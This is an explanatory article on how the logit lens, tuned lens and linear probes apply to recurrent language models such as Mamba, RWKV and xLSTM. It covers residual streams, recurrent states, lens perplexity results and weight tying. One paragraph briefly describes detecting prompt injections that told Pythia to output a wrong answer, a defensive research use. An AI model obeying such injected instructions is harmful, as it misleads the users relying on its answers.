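# Logit lens, tuned lens and linear probes on recurrent language models

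## What do these methods read, and what is there to read in a recurrent model?

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the linear probe are methods for studying a neural language model's activations, the vectors it computes between its input and its output. The two lenses turn an activation into a prediction over the model's vocabulary, while a linear probe tests whether a simple classifier can recover some fact or variable from it. All three methods became standard tools for studying transformers, the architecture behind most current language models.

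These methods were applied to recurrent language models more recently. A recurrent model processes a text one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. Older recurrent networks lost ground to the transformer, partly because the transformer can process all positions of a training text in parallel. Mamba and RWKV (both from 2023) and xLSTM (2024) removed much of that disadvantage. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) attributes the change in Mamba and RWKV to restricting the recurrence to be associative, which lets hardware combine many steps at once instead of taking them in order. At moderate sizes, the resulting models compete with transformers. In *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024), the 2.7-billion-parameter version of Mamba-2 averaged 60.2% accuracy over seven benchmark tasks, against 55.7% for Pythia-2.8B, a transformer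 trained on the same data.

Whether the three methods work equally well on such models depends first of all on what there is to read inside them.

### From tokens to predictions

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the original Mamba models). The model looks up a vector for each token and passes that vector through a stack of blocks. All blocks share a design, but each has its own learned weights. "Layer" refers to a block's place in the stack.

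Each block adds its output to the vector it receives and passes the sum to the next block. This running total, one vector per token position, is called the residual stream. In the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Mamba-1, each vector is 2,560 numbers long at every layer. After the final block, the model normalises the vector (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that produces one score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

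A transformer block has two main components. Attention moves information between token positions, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) combines the two into a single smaller unit and stacks twice as many of them, so layer numbers in the two architectures do not correspond. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compares the geometry of activations across architectures and matches layer 24 of Mamba-1.4B with layer 12 of the transformer Pythia-1.4B, because both are halfway through their models.

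### The three methods

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the residual-stream vector at an intermediate layer, skips the remaining blocks, and applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding. This gives a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and the distributions from successive layers form a prediction trajectory.

The tuned lens, introduced in 2023, refines the logit lens by applying a trained correction before it. Each layer has its own correction, an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) called a translator. Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts each translator to bring its layer's distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution.

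A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on frozen activations to predict a known label, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the label is linearly readable from those activations, though the model may not use it.

Lenses and probes have different input requirements, and the difference matters for recurrent models. A lens needs a vector that the unembedding can accept, so the vector must have the same length as the residual stream and use roughly the same coordinates as the final layer. A probe can be trained on any vector if labelled examples are available.

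### Recurrence over tokens

Most of the recurrent language models in question follow one scheme, or a close variant of it. At token $t$, a block updates its recurrent state $s_t$ and then reads an output $y_t$ from it:

$$s_t = A_t\, s_{t-1} + B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\, s_t$$

$x_t$ is the block's input at that token, after some preprocessing. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ sets how the new input enters, and $C_t$ selects what reaches the output. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024), a study of how Mamba-2 forgets, calls the two equations the "update rule" and the "query rule". This recurrence runs over tokens, unlike the recurrence over depth in Huginn, a model that sends each token through the same blocks several times before predicting.

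Unrolling the update shows what the state contains:

$$s_t = B_t x_t + A_t B_{t-1} x_{t-1} + A_t A_{t-1} B_{t-2} x_{t-2} + \dots$$

The state is a weighted sum with one term for every past position, and each term shrinks with every step that follows it. If $A$ were the number 0.9 at every step, an input from ten tokens back would keep about 35% of its original weight, and one from fifty tokens back about half a percent. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, use this expansion to estimate how much each earlier token contributes to the output of a Mamba block. They cannot separate the sum exactly into one share per original token, because the input $x_t$ has already passed through a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, and through a nonlinear function.

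Attention handles the past differently. For each token it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ and keeps both. At token $t$ it compares a query $q_t$ with every stored key and averages the values accordingly:

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The store of keys and values grows with every token, and nothing in it merges with anything else. Gu and Dao put the contrast in terms of compression. Attention does not compress the context at all, which makes it both effective and expensive, whereas a recurrent model is cheap to run because its state is finite, and its quality depends on how well that state has compressed the text.

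The two schemes are closer than they look. Without the softmax, and leaving out the scaling, the sum over past tokens rearranges:

$$\sum_{j \le t} (q_t \cdot k_j)\, v_j = \Big(\sum_{j \le t} v_j k_j^\top\Big)\, q_t$$

The matrix in brackets has a fixed size regardless of text length, and each new token adds one product $v_t k_t^\top$ to it. This is linear attention. A query that resembles one stored key mainly retrieves that key's value, but also a share of every other value whose key overlaps with the query. At most 128 keys of 128 numbers each can have no overlap with one another, so some interference is unavoidable in a long text unless the model discards old entries. Several of the architectures below add a rule for forgetting to linear attention.

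### How each architecture fills in the scheme

**Mamba-1.** A block first projects the normalised residual-stream vector up to twice its width, which gives 5,120 channels in the 2.8B model. A convolution then mixes in the three preceding tokens. Each channel $c$ has its own small state of $N = 16$ numbers, with the update

$$s_{t,c} = \exp(\Delta_{t,c} A_c) \odot s_{t-1,c} + \bar{B}_{t,c}\, x_{t,c}$$

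where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. $A_c$ holds 16 learned negative numbers, one decay rate per entry, and $\bar{B}_{t,c}$ is the input vector after rescaling by the step size. The step size $\Delta_{t,c}$ comes from the current input, and so do the vectors $B_t$ and $C_t$. Gu and Dao call this dependence on the input selection, and regard it as the main improvement on earlier state space models, in which the same update applied at every token. A large $\Delta$ wipes the old state and admits the current input; a small one preserves the state and lets the input pass unrecorded. In the simplest case, with one number per channel, the update reduces to a familiar gate:

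$$s_t = (1 - g_t)\, s_{t-1} + g_t\, x_t$$

with $g_t$ between 0 and 1. A filler word such as "um" could then receive a gate near 0 and leave the memory almost as it was. After the readout, the block multiplies the result by a second gate, projects it back down to 2,560 numbers and adds it to the residual stream.

**Mamba-2.** Dao and Gu grouped the channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels each, and gave each head a single decay:

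$$S_t = a_t\, S_{t-1} + x_t \bar{B}_t^\top, \qquad a_t = \exp(-\Delta_t \exp(A))$$

Here $S_t$ is a matrix with one row per channel in the head and one column per state dimension. The decay formula appears in this form in *StateX* (2025), a paper on enlarging the states of trained recurrent models. Since $a_t$ is one number between 0 and 1, every entry in a head's state decays at the same rate, whereas in Mamba-1 each entry has its own rate. Dao and Gu accept slightly less expressive power in exchange for faster training, which makes much larger states practical.

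**RWKV-4.** An RWKV layer pairs a "time mix" module, which carries information between tokens, with a "channel mix" module that resembles the MLP of a transformer. In version 4 the memory of the time mix consists of vectors. The main one accumulates values $v_t$ with exponential weights:

$$a_t = e^{-w} \odot a_{t-1} + e^{k_t} \odot v_t$$

A second vector $b_t$ accumulates the weights $e^{k_t}$ alone, and the readout divides the first total by the second, with a separate learned weight for the current token. Gu and Dao describe the mechanism as a ratio of two state space models. The decay $w$ is learned but is the same at every token, so the model can vary how strongly each token is added to the state but not how fast the state decays.

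**RWKV-5.** As Paulo and colleagues note, the main change in version 5 is from a vector to a matrix-valued state with several heads:

$$S_t = \mathrm{diag}(w)\, S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

This is linear attention with a fixed decay for each row of the matrix. The receptance vector $r_t$ acts as the query.

**xLSTM.** The matrix memory of xLSTM uses the same outer product with two gates, $f_t$ for forgetting and $i_t$ for input, each a single number per head that the block computes from the current token:

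$$S_t = f_t\, S_{t-1} + i_t\, k_t v_t^\top$$

*xLSTM 7B* (Beck, Pöppel and colleagues, 2025) pairs it with a normaliser $n_t = f_t n_{t-1} + i_t k_t$. The readout is $S_t^\top q_t$ divided by the absolute value of $n_t^\top q_t$. The divisor has a lower bound to prevent division by a number near zero, and the query is also scaled, which the formula here leaves out. Much like the denominator in RWKV-4, the division keeps the output in range however much the memory has accumulated.

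A vector state such as RWKV-4's can go straight into a linear probe, but a matrix state has to be either flattened into one long vector or read through a query, as the model itself does. The architectures also differ in what sets their rate of forgetting. In both Mamba versions and in xLSTM it depends on the text, so how long a token stays in memory varies between passages.

### Two places to read

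We can picture the computation as a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. At each token, the residual stream starts from the token's embedding and runs upwards, adding the output of each block in turn. Each block also has its own recurrent state, which runs sideways from token to token and never moves up to the next block. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz likewise describe the state as evolving along the sequence rather than across layers, and they measure only the residual stream.

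A recurrent model offers two places to read, the residual stream and the recurrent state. The residual stream holds one vector per token, as in a transformer. The recurrent state holds a summary of all tokens so far, and none of its entries belongs to a particular token. Instead of a recurrent state, a transformer has a cache of keys and values with separate entries for every past token.

The two differ greatly in size. The published configurations of the largest original Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models give these counts:

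| | Mamba-1 2.8B | Mamba-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 64 | 64 |
| Residual stream, one token at one layer | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| Layout of the state in one block | 5,120 channels × 16 | 80 heads × 64 × 128 |
| Recurrent state, one block | 81,920 | 655,360 |
| Recurrent state, all blocks | 5,242,880 | 41,943,040 |
| State of one block relative to the residual vector | 32 times | 256 times |

The counts exclude the few recent inputs that each block keeps for its convolution. Mamba-3, the newest model in the family, adds MLP layers between the recurrent ones, but its basic variant keeps the shapes of Mamba-2, according to the introductory post *Mamba-3 Part 1*.

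These states are large compared with a single residual-stream vector but small compared with an attention cache. In a transformer of the same width with 32 attention layers, as in Dao and Gu's baseline at this scale, the cache grows by 163,840 numbers per token if every head keeps its own keys and values. It overtakes the state of Mamba-1 2.8B after 32 tokens and that of Mamba-2 2.7B after 256. From there on, the recurrent model must fit a growing text into the same space, through a state compression that has no counterpart in a standard transformer.

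The residual stream contains only part of the information in the state. In Mamba-1, the readout at a given token reduces the 16 numbers in each channel to one, using the same 16 weights $C_t$ for all 5,120 channels. In Mamba-2, it reduces 128 numbers per channel to one. Components of the state orthogonal to $C_t$ do not affect the block's output at that token, but they can affect later outputs, when another token produces a different $C_t$. The state may therefore hold a fact that is absent from the residual stream at the current position, so a probe's failure there does not show that the model has lost the fact.

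The residual stream also influences the state. What a block writes into its state depends on the residual-stream vector it receives, which already includes whatever the blocks below have read from their own states. Paulo and colleagues saw a sign of this overlap when they steered Mamba and RWKV-5, changing the models' behaviour by adding a fixed vector to the activations. Steering either the residual stream or the state had an effect, but steering both achieved less than the sum of the two effects. They suggest that steering the residual stream may already have altered the state.

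### Why the lenses should carry over

Nothing in the definition of the logit lens or the tuned lens mentions attention. Paulo and colleagues argue that both depend conceptually on one architectural feature only, the pre-norm residual block. In such a block, normalisation applies to the input of the block and not to the running total. The block works on a rescaled copy, and the residual stream itself changes only by addition. If $h_\ell$ is the residual-stream vector that enters block $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is everything the block does, including its normalisation, then

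$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

and the vector after all $L$ blocks is

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)$$

The final vector is thus the intermediate one plus a series of corrections, and the logit lens drops the corrections. On this view, each block makes a small revision to an existing prediction. The sum has the same form whether $F_k$ uses a cache of keys and values or a recurrent state to compute its correction. With a recurrent state, $F_k$ depends on earlier tokens through $s_{t-1}$ as well as on $h_k$.

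The recurrent models meet the condition. Gu and Dao interleave their Mamba blocks with standard normalisation and residual connections. *StateX* writes the output of a Mamba-2 layer as the block's output plus its input. The extra normalisation that Dao and Gu added to Mamba-2 sits inside the block, just before the output projection, so it doesn't alter this sum. xLSTM 7B uses two residual connections per block, one around the matrix memory and one around the MLP. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz can therefore write the residual updates of a transformer and of Mamba as the same equation with a different function in it. In work that partly inspired the tuned lens, Alain and Bengio (2016) used linear probes to extract predictions from the middle layers of residual networks for image classification, which have neither attention nor a recurrent state.

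The argument is least secure for the original 2017 transformer, which normalises after each addition. This rescales the whole running total at every step, so the final vector is no longer a plain sum. Paulo and colleagues consider it unclear whether the idea of a gradually revised prediction fits such models. This matters little in practice, because almost all recent transformers normalise the input to each layer instead.

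This argument shows that the lens is well defined at every layer of a recurrent model, but not that its output will make sense. An early block may write information in directions that the unembedding decodes incorrectly, and later blocks may then convert that information into a usable form. The tuned lens uses a translator to correct for such mismatches, but we would have to measure how large they are in Mamba or RWKV.

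This argument does not support applying a lens to the recurrent state, because the state is not a term in the sum and contributes only through the readout. In Mamba-1 2.8B, a single block's state also has 81,920 numbers, while the unembedding takes 2,560. A lens on the state therefore needs an additional map between the two spaces, which *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) obtains from average derivatives and calls a Jacobian lens. Linear probes don't need this map, but the state's size is a problem for them too. A probe for a yes-or-no label on the state of one Mamba-2 block has 655,360 weights. With a few thousand labelled examples, it could separate the training set perfectly by chance, so a result on the state needs stricter controls than the same result on the residual stream.

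## Do the intermediate layers of Mamba and RWKV decode into next-token predictions?

Paulo and colleagues applied the logit lens and the tuned lens to Mamba-1 and RWKV-4. The intermediate layers of both models decode into next-token predictions, which improve with depth much as they do in transformers. How much this reveals about the models depends on what the two lenses compute and what training adds to the tuned lens.

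### From the residual sum to the two lenses

Let $W_U$ be the unembedding, with one row per vocabulary token, and let Norm be the model's final normalisation. Applied to the residual sum, they give the model's logits exactly, for any choice of $\ell$:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\Big)$$

The logit lens sets the sum over later blocks to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

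The lens needs no training. After the last block, the sum over remaining blocks is empty, so the lens returns the model's own output. At any earlier layer, it gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining blocks added nothing.

Zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement for the missing sum, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out. If the later blocks add roughly the same large vector to every token, the model can come to rely on it as a constant, and without it the unembedding receives a vector unlike any it met in training. Their first repair is to put a learned constant $b_\ell$ in place of zero. The second deals with coordinates. According to the documentation of the *Tuned Lens* software, representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from one layer to the next, so the lens also needs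 a matrix $A_\ell$ that converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the final layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ is the translator for layer $\ell$. Training starts from the identity (no change at all, which is the plain logit lens) and minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over many tokens, between the model's final distribution $p$ and the lens's distribution $q_\ell$:

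$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and large when the lens assigns low probability to a token to which the model assigns high probability. Belrose and colleagues used the model's own prediction as the target rather than the actual next token, so that training would not push the translator to learn facts about language that the model has not learned.

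At the width of Mamba-1 2.8B, the translator's matrix $A_\ell$ has about 6.6 million entries, whereas a new unembedding for one layer would have about 128 million. Belrose and colleagues found that training new unembeddings took longer than training translators and often gave worse predictions. Their translators needed 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set for one model took less than an hour to train on eight GPUs.

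### A worked example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens (*tea*, *milk* and *the*) and a residual stream of two numbers. The unembedding rows are (2, 0) for *tea*, (0, 2) for *milk* and (−1, −1) for *the*. We can leave out normalisation because, in its simplest form, it divides the vector by its overall size, which does not change the order of the scores.

In one context the final vector is (2, 0). The logits are 4, 0 and −2, and the model predicts *tea* with 98% probability. At a middle layer, the vector for the same token is (−2, 0). In a second context the final vector is (0, 2), the model predicts *milk*, and the middle vector is (0, −2). The middle vectors distinguish the two contexts, but their coordinates are swapped relative to the final vectors, and they lack the offset of (2, 2) that the later blocks always add.

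For the first context, the possible readings of the middle layer are:

| Reading | Vector that reaches the unembedding | *tea* | *milk* | *the* | Divergence from the final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (−2, 0) | 0.2% | 11.9% | 87.9% | 8.6 bits |
| Constant $b = (2, 2)$ only | (0, 2) | 1.8% | 98.0% | 0.2% | 5.5 bits |
| Constant, and a matrix that swaps the two numbers | (2, 0) | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0 |

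The raw lens predicts *the* in both contexts. Adding the constant removes this bias, but the lens then predicts *milk* where the model will output *tea*, and vice versa. The swap corrects both errors.

A translator can be perfect here only because the later blocks apply the same affine map in both contexts. In a real model, the later blocks also perform computations that depend on the context, which no fixed translator can reproduce. In a recurrent model, these include retrieving earlier words from the recurrent state. The divergence that remains after training therefore measures what the later blocks contribute beyond a change of coordinates.

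### Earlier results on transformers

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to a 48-block version of the transformer GPT-2. The predictions converged gradually on the final distribution and often came close to it well before the last layer. Some early guesses were wrong but sensible. For example, after "model with 175", where the text continues with "billion", the lens first gave "million" and the model's final prediction was a comma. The early layers almost never decoded into the input token. nostalgebraist's explanation was that residual connections make it easy for a block to leave a vector mostly unchanged, so successive layers tend to keep the same coordinates, while a penalty on large weights during training encourages the model to spread its work over many small changes.

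The logit lens worked less well on other transformer families. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Belrose and colleagues also measured the lens's systematic bias by comparing its average prediction over many texts with the average final prediction. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differed by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens greatly reduced the bias and gave lower perplexity across the model families they tested.

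Part of the trouble with the raw lens comes from a few coordinates of the residual stream that have very high variance and are spread unevenly over the layers. The lens may depend on such a coordinate at one layer and miss it at another. Some recurrent models have these coordinates too. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* reports that one of the 2,560 coordinates in the middle of Mamba-2 2.7B is 128 times as large as the median coordinate, and that it accounts for 85% of the vector's squared length on average over the middle half of the network. In Mamba-1 2.8B, the largest coordinate accounts for only about 20%. The reason for using a translator therefore applies to models without attention too, though more strongly to some than to others.

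Prediction trajectories can also be useful in themselves, for example to detect prompt injections. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions with and without an injected instruction to print a wrong answer. Outlier detectors trained only on the trajectories of normal prompts separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. Belrose and colleagues also counted how many layers a question needed before the top prediction stopped changing. Questions that needed more layers tended to be ones the model had learned later in training, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.66 over eleven tasks.

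### The lenses on Mamba and RWKV-4

Paulo and colleagues repeated the basic measurement on recurrent models, following the tuned-lens paper's set-up as closely as they could. They trained tuned lenses for Mamba-1 with 790 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-4, using Pythia as the transformer for comparison. All of these models were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of mostly English documents, and the team fitted the lenses on a slice of its validation set. Differences between the lenses are therefore unlikely to come from the training text.

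The measure was perplexity, which reflects how much probability a lens gives to the actual next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among 20 tokens. The comparison matches layers by their fraction of total depth because layer numbers do not correspond across the architectures.

In every model, the tuned lens had significantly lower perplexity than the logit lens at each layer, and its perplexity fell from each layer to the next. Both results match the findings on transformers. With the logit lens, Mamba's perplexity was similar to RWKV-4's in the later layers but much higher in the early ones. Paulo and colleagues attribute this difference to Mamba's tied embeddings.

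*Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025) is the published version, with a new title but the same lens findings. Its main plot compares Mamba 1.4B, Pythia 1.4B and RWKV 1.5B, which is closer in size to the other two than the 3-billion-parameter RWKV model listed in the text. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 35 bits per byte. A uniform guess over 50,000 tokens has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, or about 4 bits per byte if a token covers four bytes. Values far above 4 mean that a lens is confidently wrong, like the raw lens in the worked example, which gave the right token a probability of 0.2% when a uniform guess would have given it a third. Since the tuned lens is better at every layer, the highest values come from the logit lens.

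Paulo and colleagues also show one tuned-lens trajectory, from the 130-million-parameter Mamba on a short text that repeats phrases such as "like this" and "like that". The lens decodes the early layers into the input tokens and the later layers into the correct next tokens.

A tuned lens that beats a uniform guess at an early layer is weak evidence that the model has begun to form a prediction there. A translator applied directly to the token embeddings, before any block has run, could already learn which tokens tend to follow which, and would predict "of" after "because" fairly often. The steady improvement from layer to layer is better evidence, because all translators have the same form and training target, and only the activations differ.

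*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* tests both lenses on Mamba-2 2.7B as baselines for its work on the recurrent state. It scores how highly a lens ranks a known intermediate concept at its best layer, for example *Seattle* in a question that mentions only the Space Needle. The logit lens scored higher on Mamba-2 than on Pythia-2.8B in all six task families, but it had 63 layers to choose from in Mamba-2 and only 31 in Pythia. The tuned lens beat the logit lens in five of the six families on Pythia but in only three on Mamba-2. This doesn't contradict the perplexity results, because translators are trained to reproduce the final prediction, and nothing in that training specifically rewards preserving a concept that the model uses to reach its answer but does not output.

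### Does each block refine a running guess?

Belrose and colleagues call the gradual revision of a prediction from block to block iterative inference. The idea comes from work on image classifiers by Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), whose theoretical argument covers any network with residual connections. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss that results from decoding the vector $h$ directly. If each block's output is small, then to a first approximation

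$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_\ell) + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} \Big\langle F_k(h_k),\ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_k)}{\partial h_k} \Big\rangle$$

Each inner product measures whether a block moves the vector in a direction that raises or lowers the loss. Training lowers the total, so it encourages each block, recurrent or not, to move the vector against the gradient.

We would expect perplexity to fall monotonically across layers if this account held for Mamba and RWKV-4, but the fall is indirect evidence because perplexity averages over many tokens. Even if the model settled each token's prediction in a single jump, the average would fall smoothly if the jumps happened at different layers for different tokens. Something like this happened in one of nostalgebraist's GPT-2 examples, where the text repeated a sentence about plasma. The word "plasma" became the top prediction only in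 the very last layers, although the repetition was plain from the input.

The evidence for transformers is more direct. Belrose and colleagues compared each block's output with the gradient in Pythia 6.9B and found that, at every layer, the two had negative cosine similarity at least 95% of the time. The similarities never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but nearly all were far larger than chance would produce between vectors of that dimension. When they deleted blocks one at a time, only deleting the first did serious damage, which suggests that neighbouring layers hold similar representations. Paulo and colleagues did not repeat either test on a recurrent model.

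They also did not repeat the causal test of the tuned lens, so we do not know whether what a lens decodes in Mamba or RWKV-4 also affects the model's output. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes the logit lens as correlational because it decodes an activation without testing what role the decoded tokens play in the computation. Belrose and colleagues addressed this problem by finding the directions that most affected the tuned lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M and then erasing them from the model's activations. Directions that had a larger effect on the lens also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

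### Regression inside a small Mamba

In *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) looked for iterative inference in a setting where the error of each layer's guess can be measured. They trained 24-layer Mamba models and 12-layer transformers, each with about 10 million parameters, to infer a function from examples in the prompt. In the linear task, the prompt contained 40 examples of a hidden linear function, each pairing a vector of 20 numbers with a single-number output. The prompt ended with a new input, and the model had to predict its output.

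To read layer $\ell$, they applied the model's own output decoder $g$ to the activation $z_\ell$ and adjusted the result with only two fitted numbers:

$$\hat{y}_\ell = a_\ell\, g(z_\ell) + b_\ell$$

This resembles a very restricted tuned lens, except that $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are fitted to the true answers rather than the model's final output. With two parameters, the probe has almost no capacity to solve the task by itself. For each of 128 hidden functions, Grazzi and colleagues fitted both parameters on ten new inputs and measured the error on forty others.

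On two kinds of linear regression, each layer of Mamba and of the transformer removed a roughly constant fraction of the remaining error, as a step-by-step optimisation method does. By the last layer, both models did better than 24 steps of ordinary gradient descent on the same examples. After the first few layers, the scale was also close to one and the shift close to zero, so Mamba's intermediate layers already used nearly the same output coordinates as its last layer, which the raw logit lens requires.

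Other tasks fit the account less well. The error began to fall only after some layers when the hidden function was a small neural network, and it stayed high for more than half of the depth when the function was a decision tree, again in both architectures. On prompts with 160 examples, four times the number used in training, Mamba's error fell to a minimum in the middle layers and then rose towards the output. Belrose and colleagues saw a similar reversal in transformers given incorrect demonstrations, where predictions from some intermediate layers were more accurate than the final ones. Average prediction quality over ordinary text can improve at every layer even though predictions for particular inputs get worse.

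The layer at which an answer becomes readable seems to depend heavily on the task. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes on small four-layer models using exact algorithmic tasks. For parity (whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones), the probe score on Mamba was only 0.11, 0.21 and 0.45 at the first three layers, then 0.997 at the fourth. Mamba-2's scores were nearly the same. On a task with nested brackets, Mamba's score was already 0.81 at the first layer and 0.999 at the second.

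A recurrent model can also refine an estimate from one token to the next. *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (2025) analyzes a simplified Mamba theoretically and shows that it learns the hidden function by aligning its hidden state with the context one token at a time. A lens trajectory follows a single token up through the layers, so it would miss most of this process. The evidence from Grazzi and colleagues concerns refinement across layers, and both kinds could operate in the same model.

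### Models without a test

The layer-by-layer perplexity results cover Mamba-1 up to 2.8 billion parameters and RWKV-4 up to 3 billion. Paulo and colleagues used RWKV-5 only for steering and did not report lenses for it. They excluded StripedHyena, a 7-billion-parameter hybrid, because it has attention blocks and so did not meet their definition of a recurrent network. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* adds the concept-recovery scores for Mamba-2 and applies the logit lens to one hybrid, Nemotron-3.5. Neither study includes RWKV-6, RWKV-7 or xLSTM. A lens would be easy to apply to any of these that has the same residual design as related models, but the output might not be readable, as the failures on GPT-Neo and BLOOM show.

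Paulo and colleagues also report a single perplexity for each layer, averaged over positions in the text. This average would not show whether the middle layers become harder to decode as the text grows longer, which could happen because the state has to compress more preceding text at later positions.

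## Why are Mamba's early layers harder to decode?

Paulo and colleagues compared tuned lenses for several sizes of Mamba, Pythia and RWKV-4. Perplexity fell with depth in all three families, but at every size Mamba's lens had higher perplexity than the other two at the same fraction of depth. Mamba predicts text about as well as transformers of its size, so a weaker model is unlikely to explain the gap. Mamba's earliest layers also decode into the input token.

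Paulo and colleagues attribute both observations to tied embeddings. Mamba uses one matrix both to look up the vectors of input tokens and to score output tokens, while the Pythia and RWKV-4 models use separate matrices. The paper states this as the cause of the logit lens result but only hypothesizes that it explains the tuned lens result. Paulo and colleagues did not test that hypothesis by comparing tied and untied versions of the same model.

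### What tying does to the logit lens

Let $e_v$ be the row of the shared matrix for token $v$. Before any block has run, the residual-stream vector for an input token $x$ is just $e_x$. Leaving out the final normalisation, the logit lens gives token $v$ the score

$$z_v = e_v \cdot e_x$$

At layer zero, the input token's score is $|e_x|^2$, the squared length of its own vector. Another token can score higher only if its vector is longer and points in a similar direction, so the lens usually predicts that the input token will repeat. The scores are also symmetric, so "York" after "New" gets the same score as "New" after "York", although only the first is common in text.

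Suppose a text repeats *salt and pepper* without end, and the shared vectors are (2, 0) for *salt*, (0, 2) for *and* and (−1, −1) for *pepper*. The last column below shows what happens if a translator first multiplies the vector by

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Input token | Correct next token | Logit lens: input token | Logit lens: correct token | With $A$: correct token |
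|---|---|---|---|---|
| *salt* | *and* | 98.0% | 1.8% | 98.0% |
| *and* | *pepper* | 98.0% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| *pepper* | *salt* | 96.5% | 1.8% | 84.4% |

A uniform guess would give the correct token a 33% probability, so the logit lens does far worse than guessing. With separate matrices, the model could avoid this problem by learning, for example, (0, 2) as the input vector for *salt*, which the unembedding already decodes into *and*.

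Tying the input and output embeddings explains why the logit lens is confidently wrong at first, but not how many layers this lasts. The input token's embedding remains part of the running total at every layer, so the lens keeps predicting that token until the blocks add something that cancels or outweighs the embedding. Because words seldom repeat immediately, a trained model has to do this by the last layer, but it could do so early or late.

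Like Mamba, GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to decode vectors into tokens. Yet nostalgebraist found in *interpreting GPT* that after a single block, the vector already decoded into something closer to the final output than to the input. Some trace of the input survived. The input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands among some 50,000 tokens, and the first occurrence of the rare word "plasma" stayed much more visible. Sharing the matrix is therefore not enough to produce a long run of layers that decode into the input. Recurrence is not necessary either, because the transformers BLOOM and OPT-125M show the same behaviour.

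### Why the tuned lens might also suffer

The matrix $A$ in the example fully corrects the tied lens, and a translator can learn such a matrix. If tying only put the early vectors in the wrong coordinates, a well-trained tuned lens would remove the gap between Mamba and the other models. The gap remains, so either tying has another effect or the translators were not well trained.

The closest test so far is on transformers. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, trained tuned lenses on three pairs of models, each with one tied and one untied member. At the input layer, the divergence from the model's final distribution was approximately:

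| Tied model | Untied model | Divergence, tied | Divergence, untied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | OLMo-1B-0724 | 9.2 bits | 7.0 bits |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Pythia-2.8B | 17 bits | 7 bits |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | 25 bits | 12 bits |

In every pair, the tied model was harder to decode in the early layers, and the difference shrank with depth. In the GPT-Neo and Qwen3 pairs, the curves began to converge around layer 10. This resembles the gap that Paulo and colleagues found, but none of these models is recurrent.

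Lopardo and colleagues trace the effect to how training shapes the matrix shared between input and output. In the first 1,000 training steps of a tied OLMo-1B, about 70% of the gradient reaching this matrix came from its output role. The finished matrix also resembles an output matrix more than an input matrix. After a linear alignment, its vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the output vectors of the untied OLMo, against 0.525 with the input vectors. The early blocks must therefore work with vectors better suited to output than to input. For example, "a" and "an" occur in much the same contexts, so their vectors in an output matrix are likely to be similar, but different words follow them. To predict those words, a translator would have to magnify the small difference between the two vectors.

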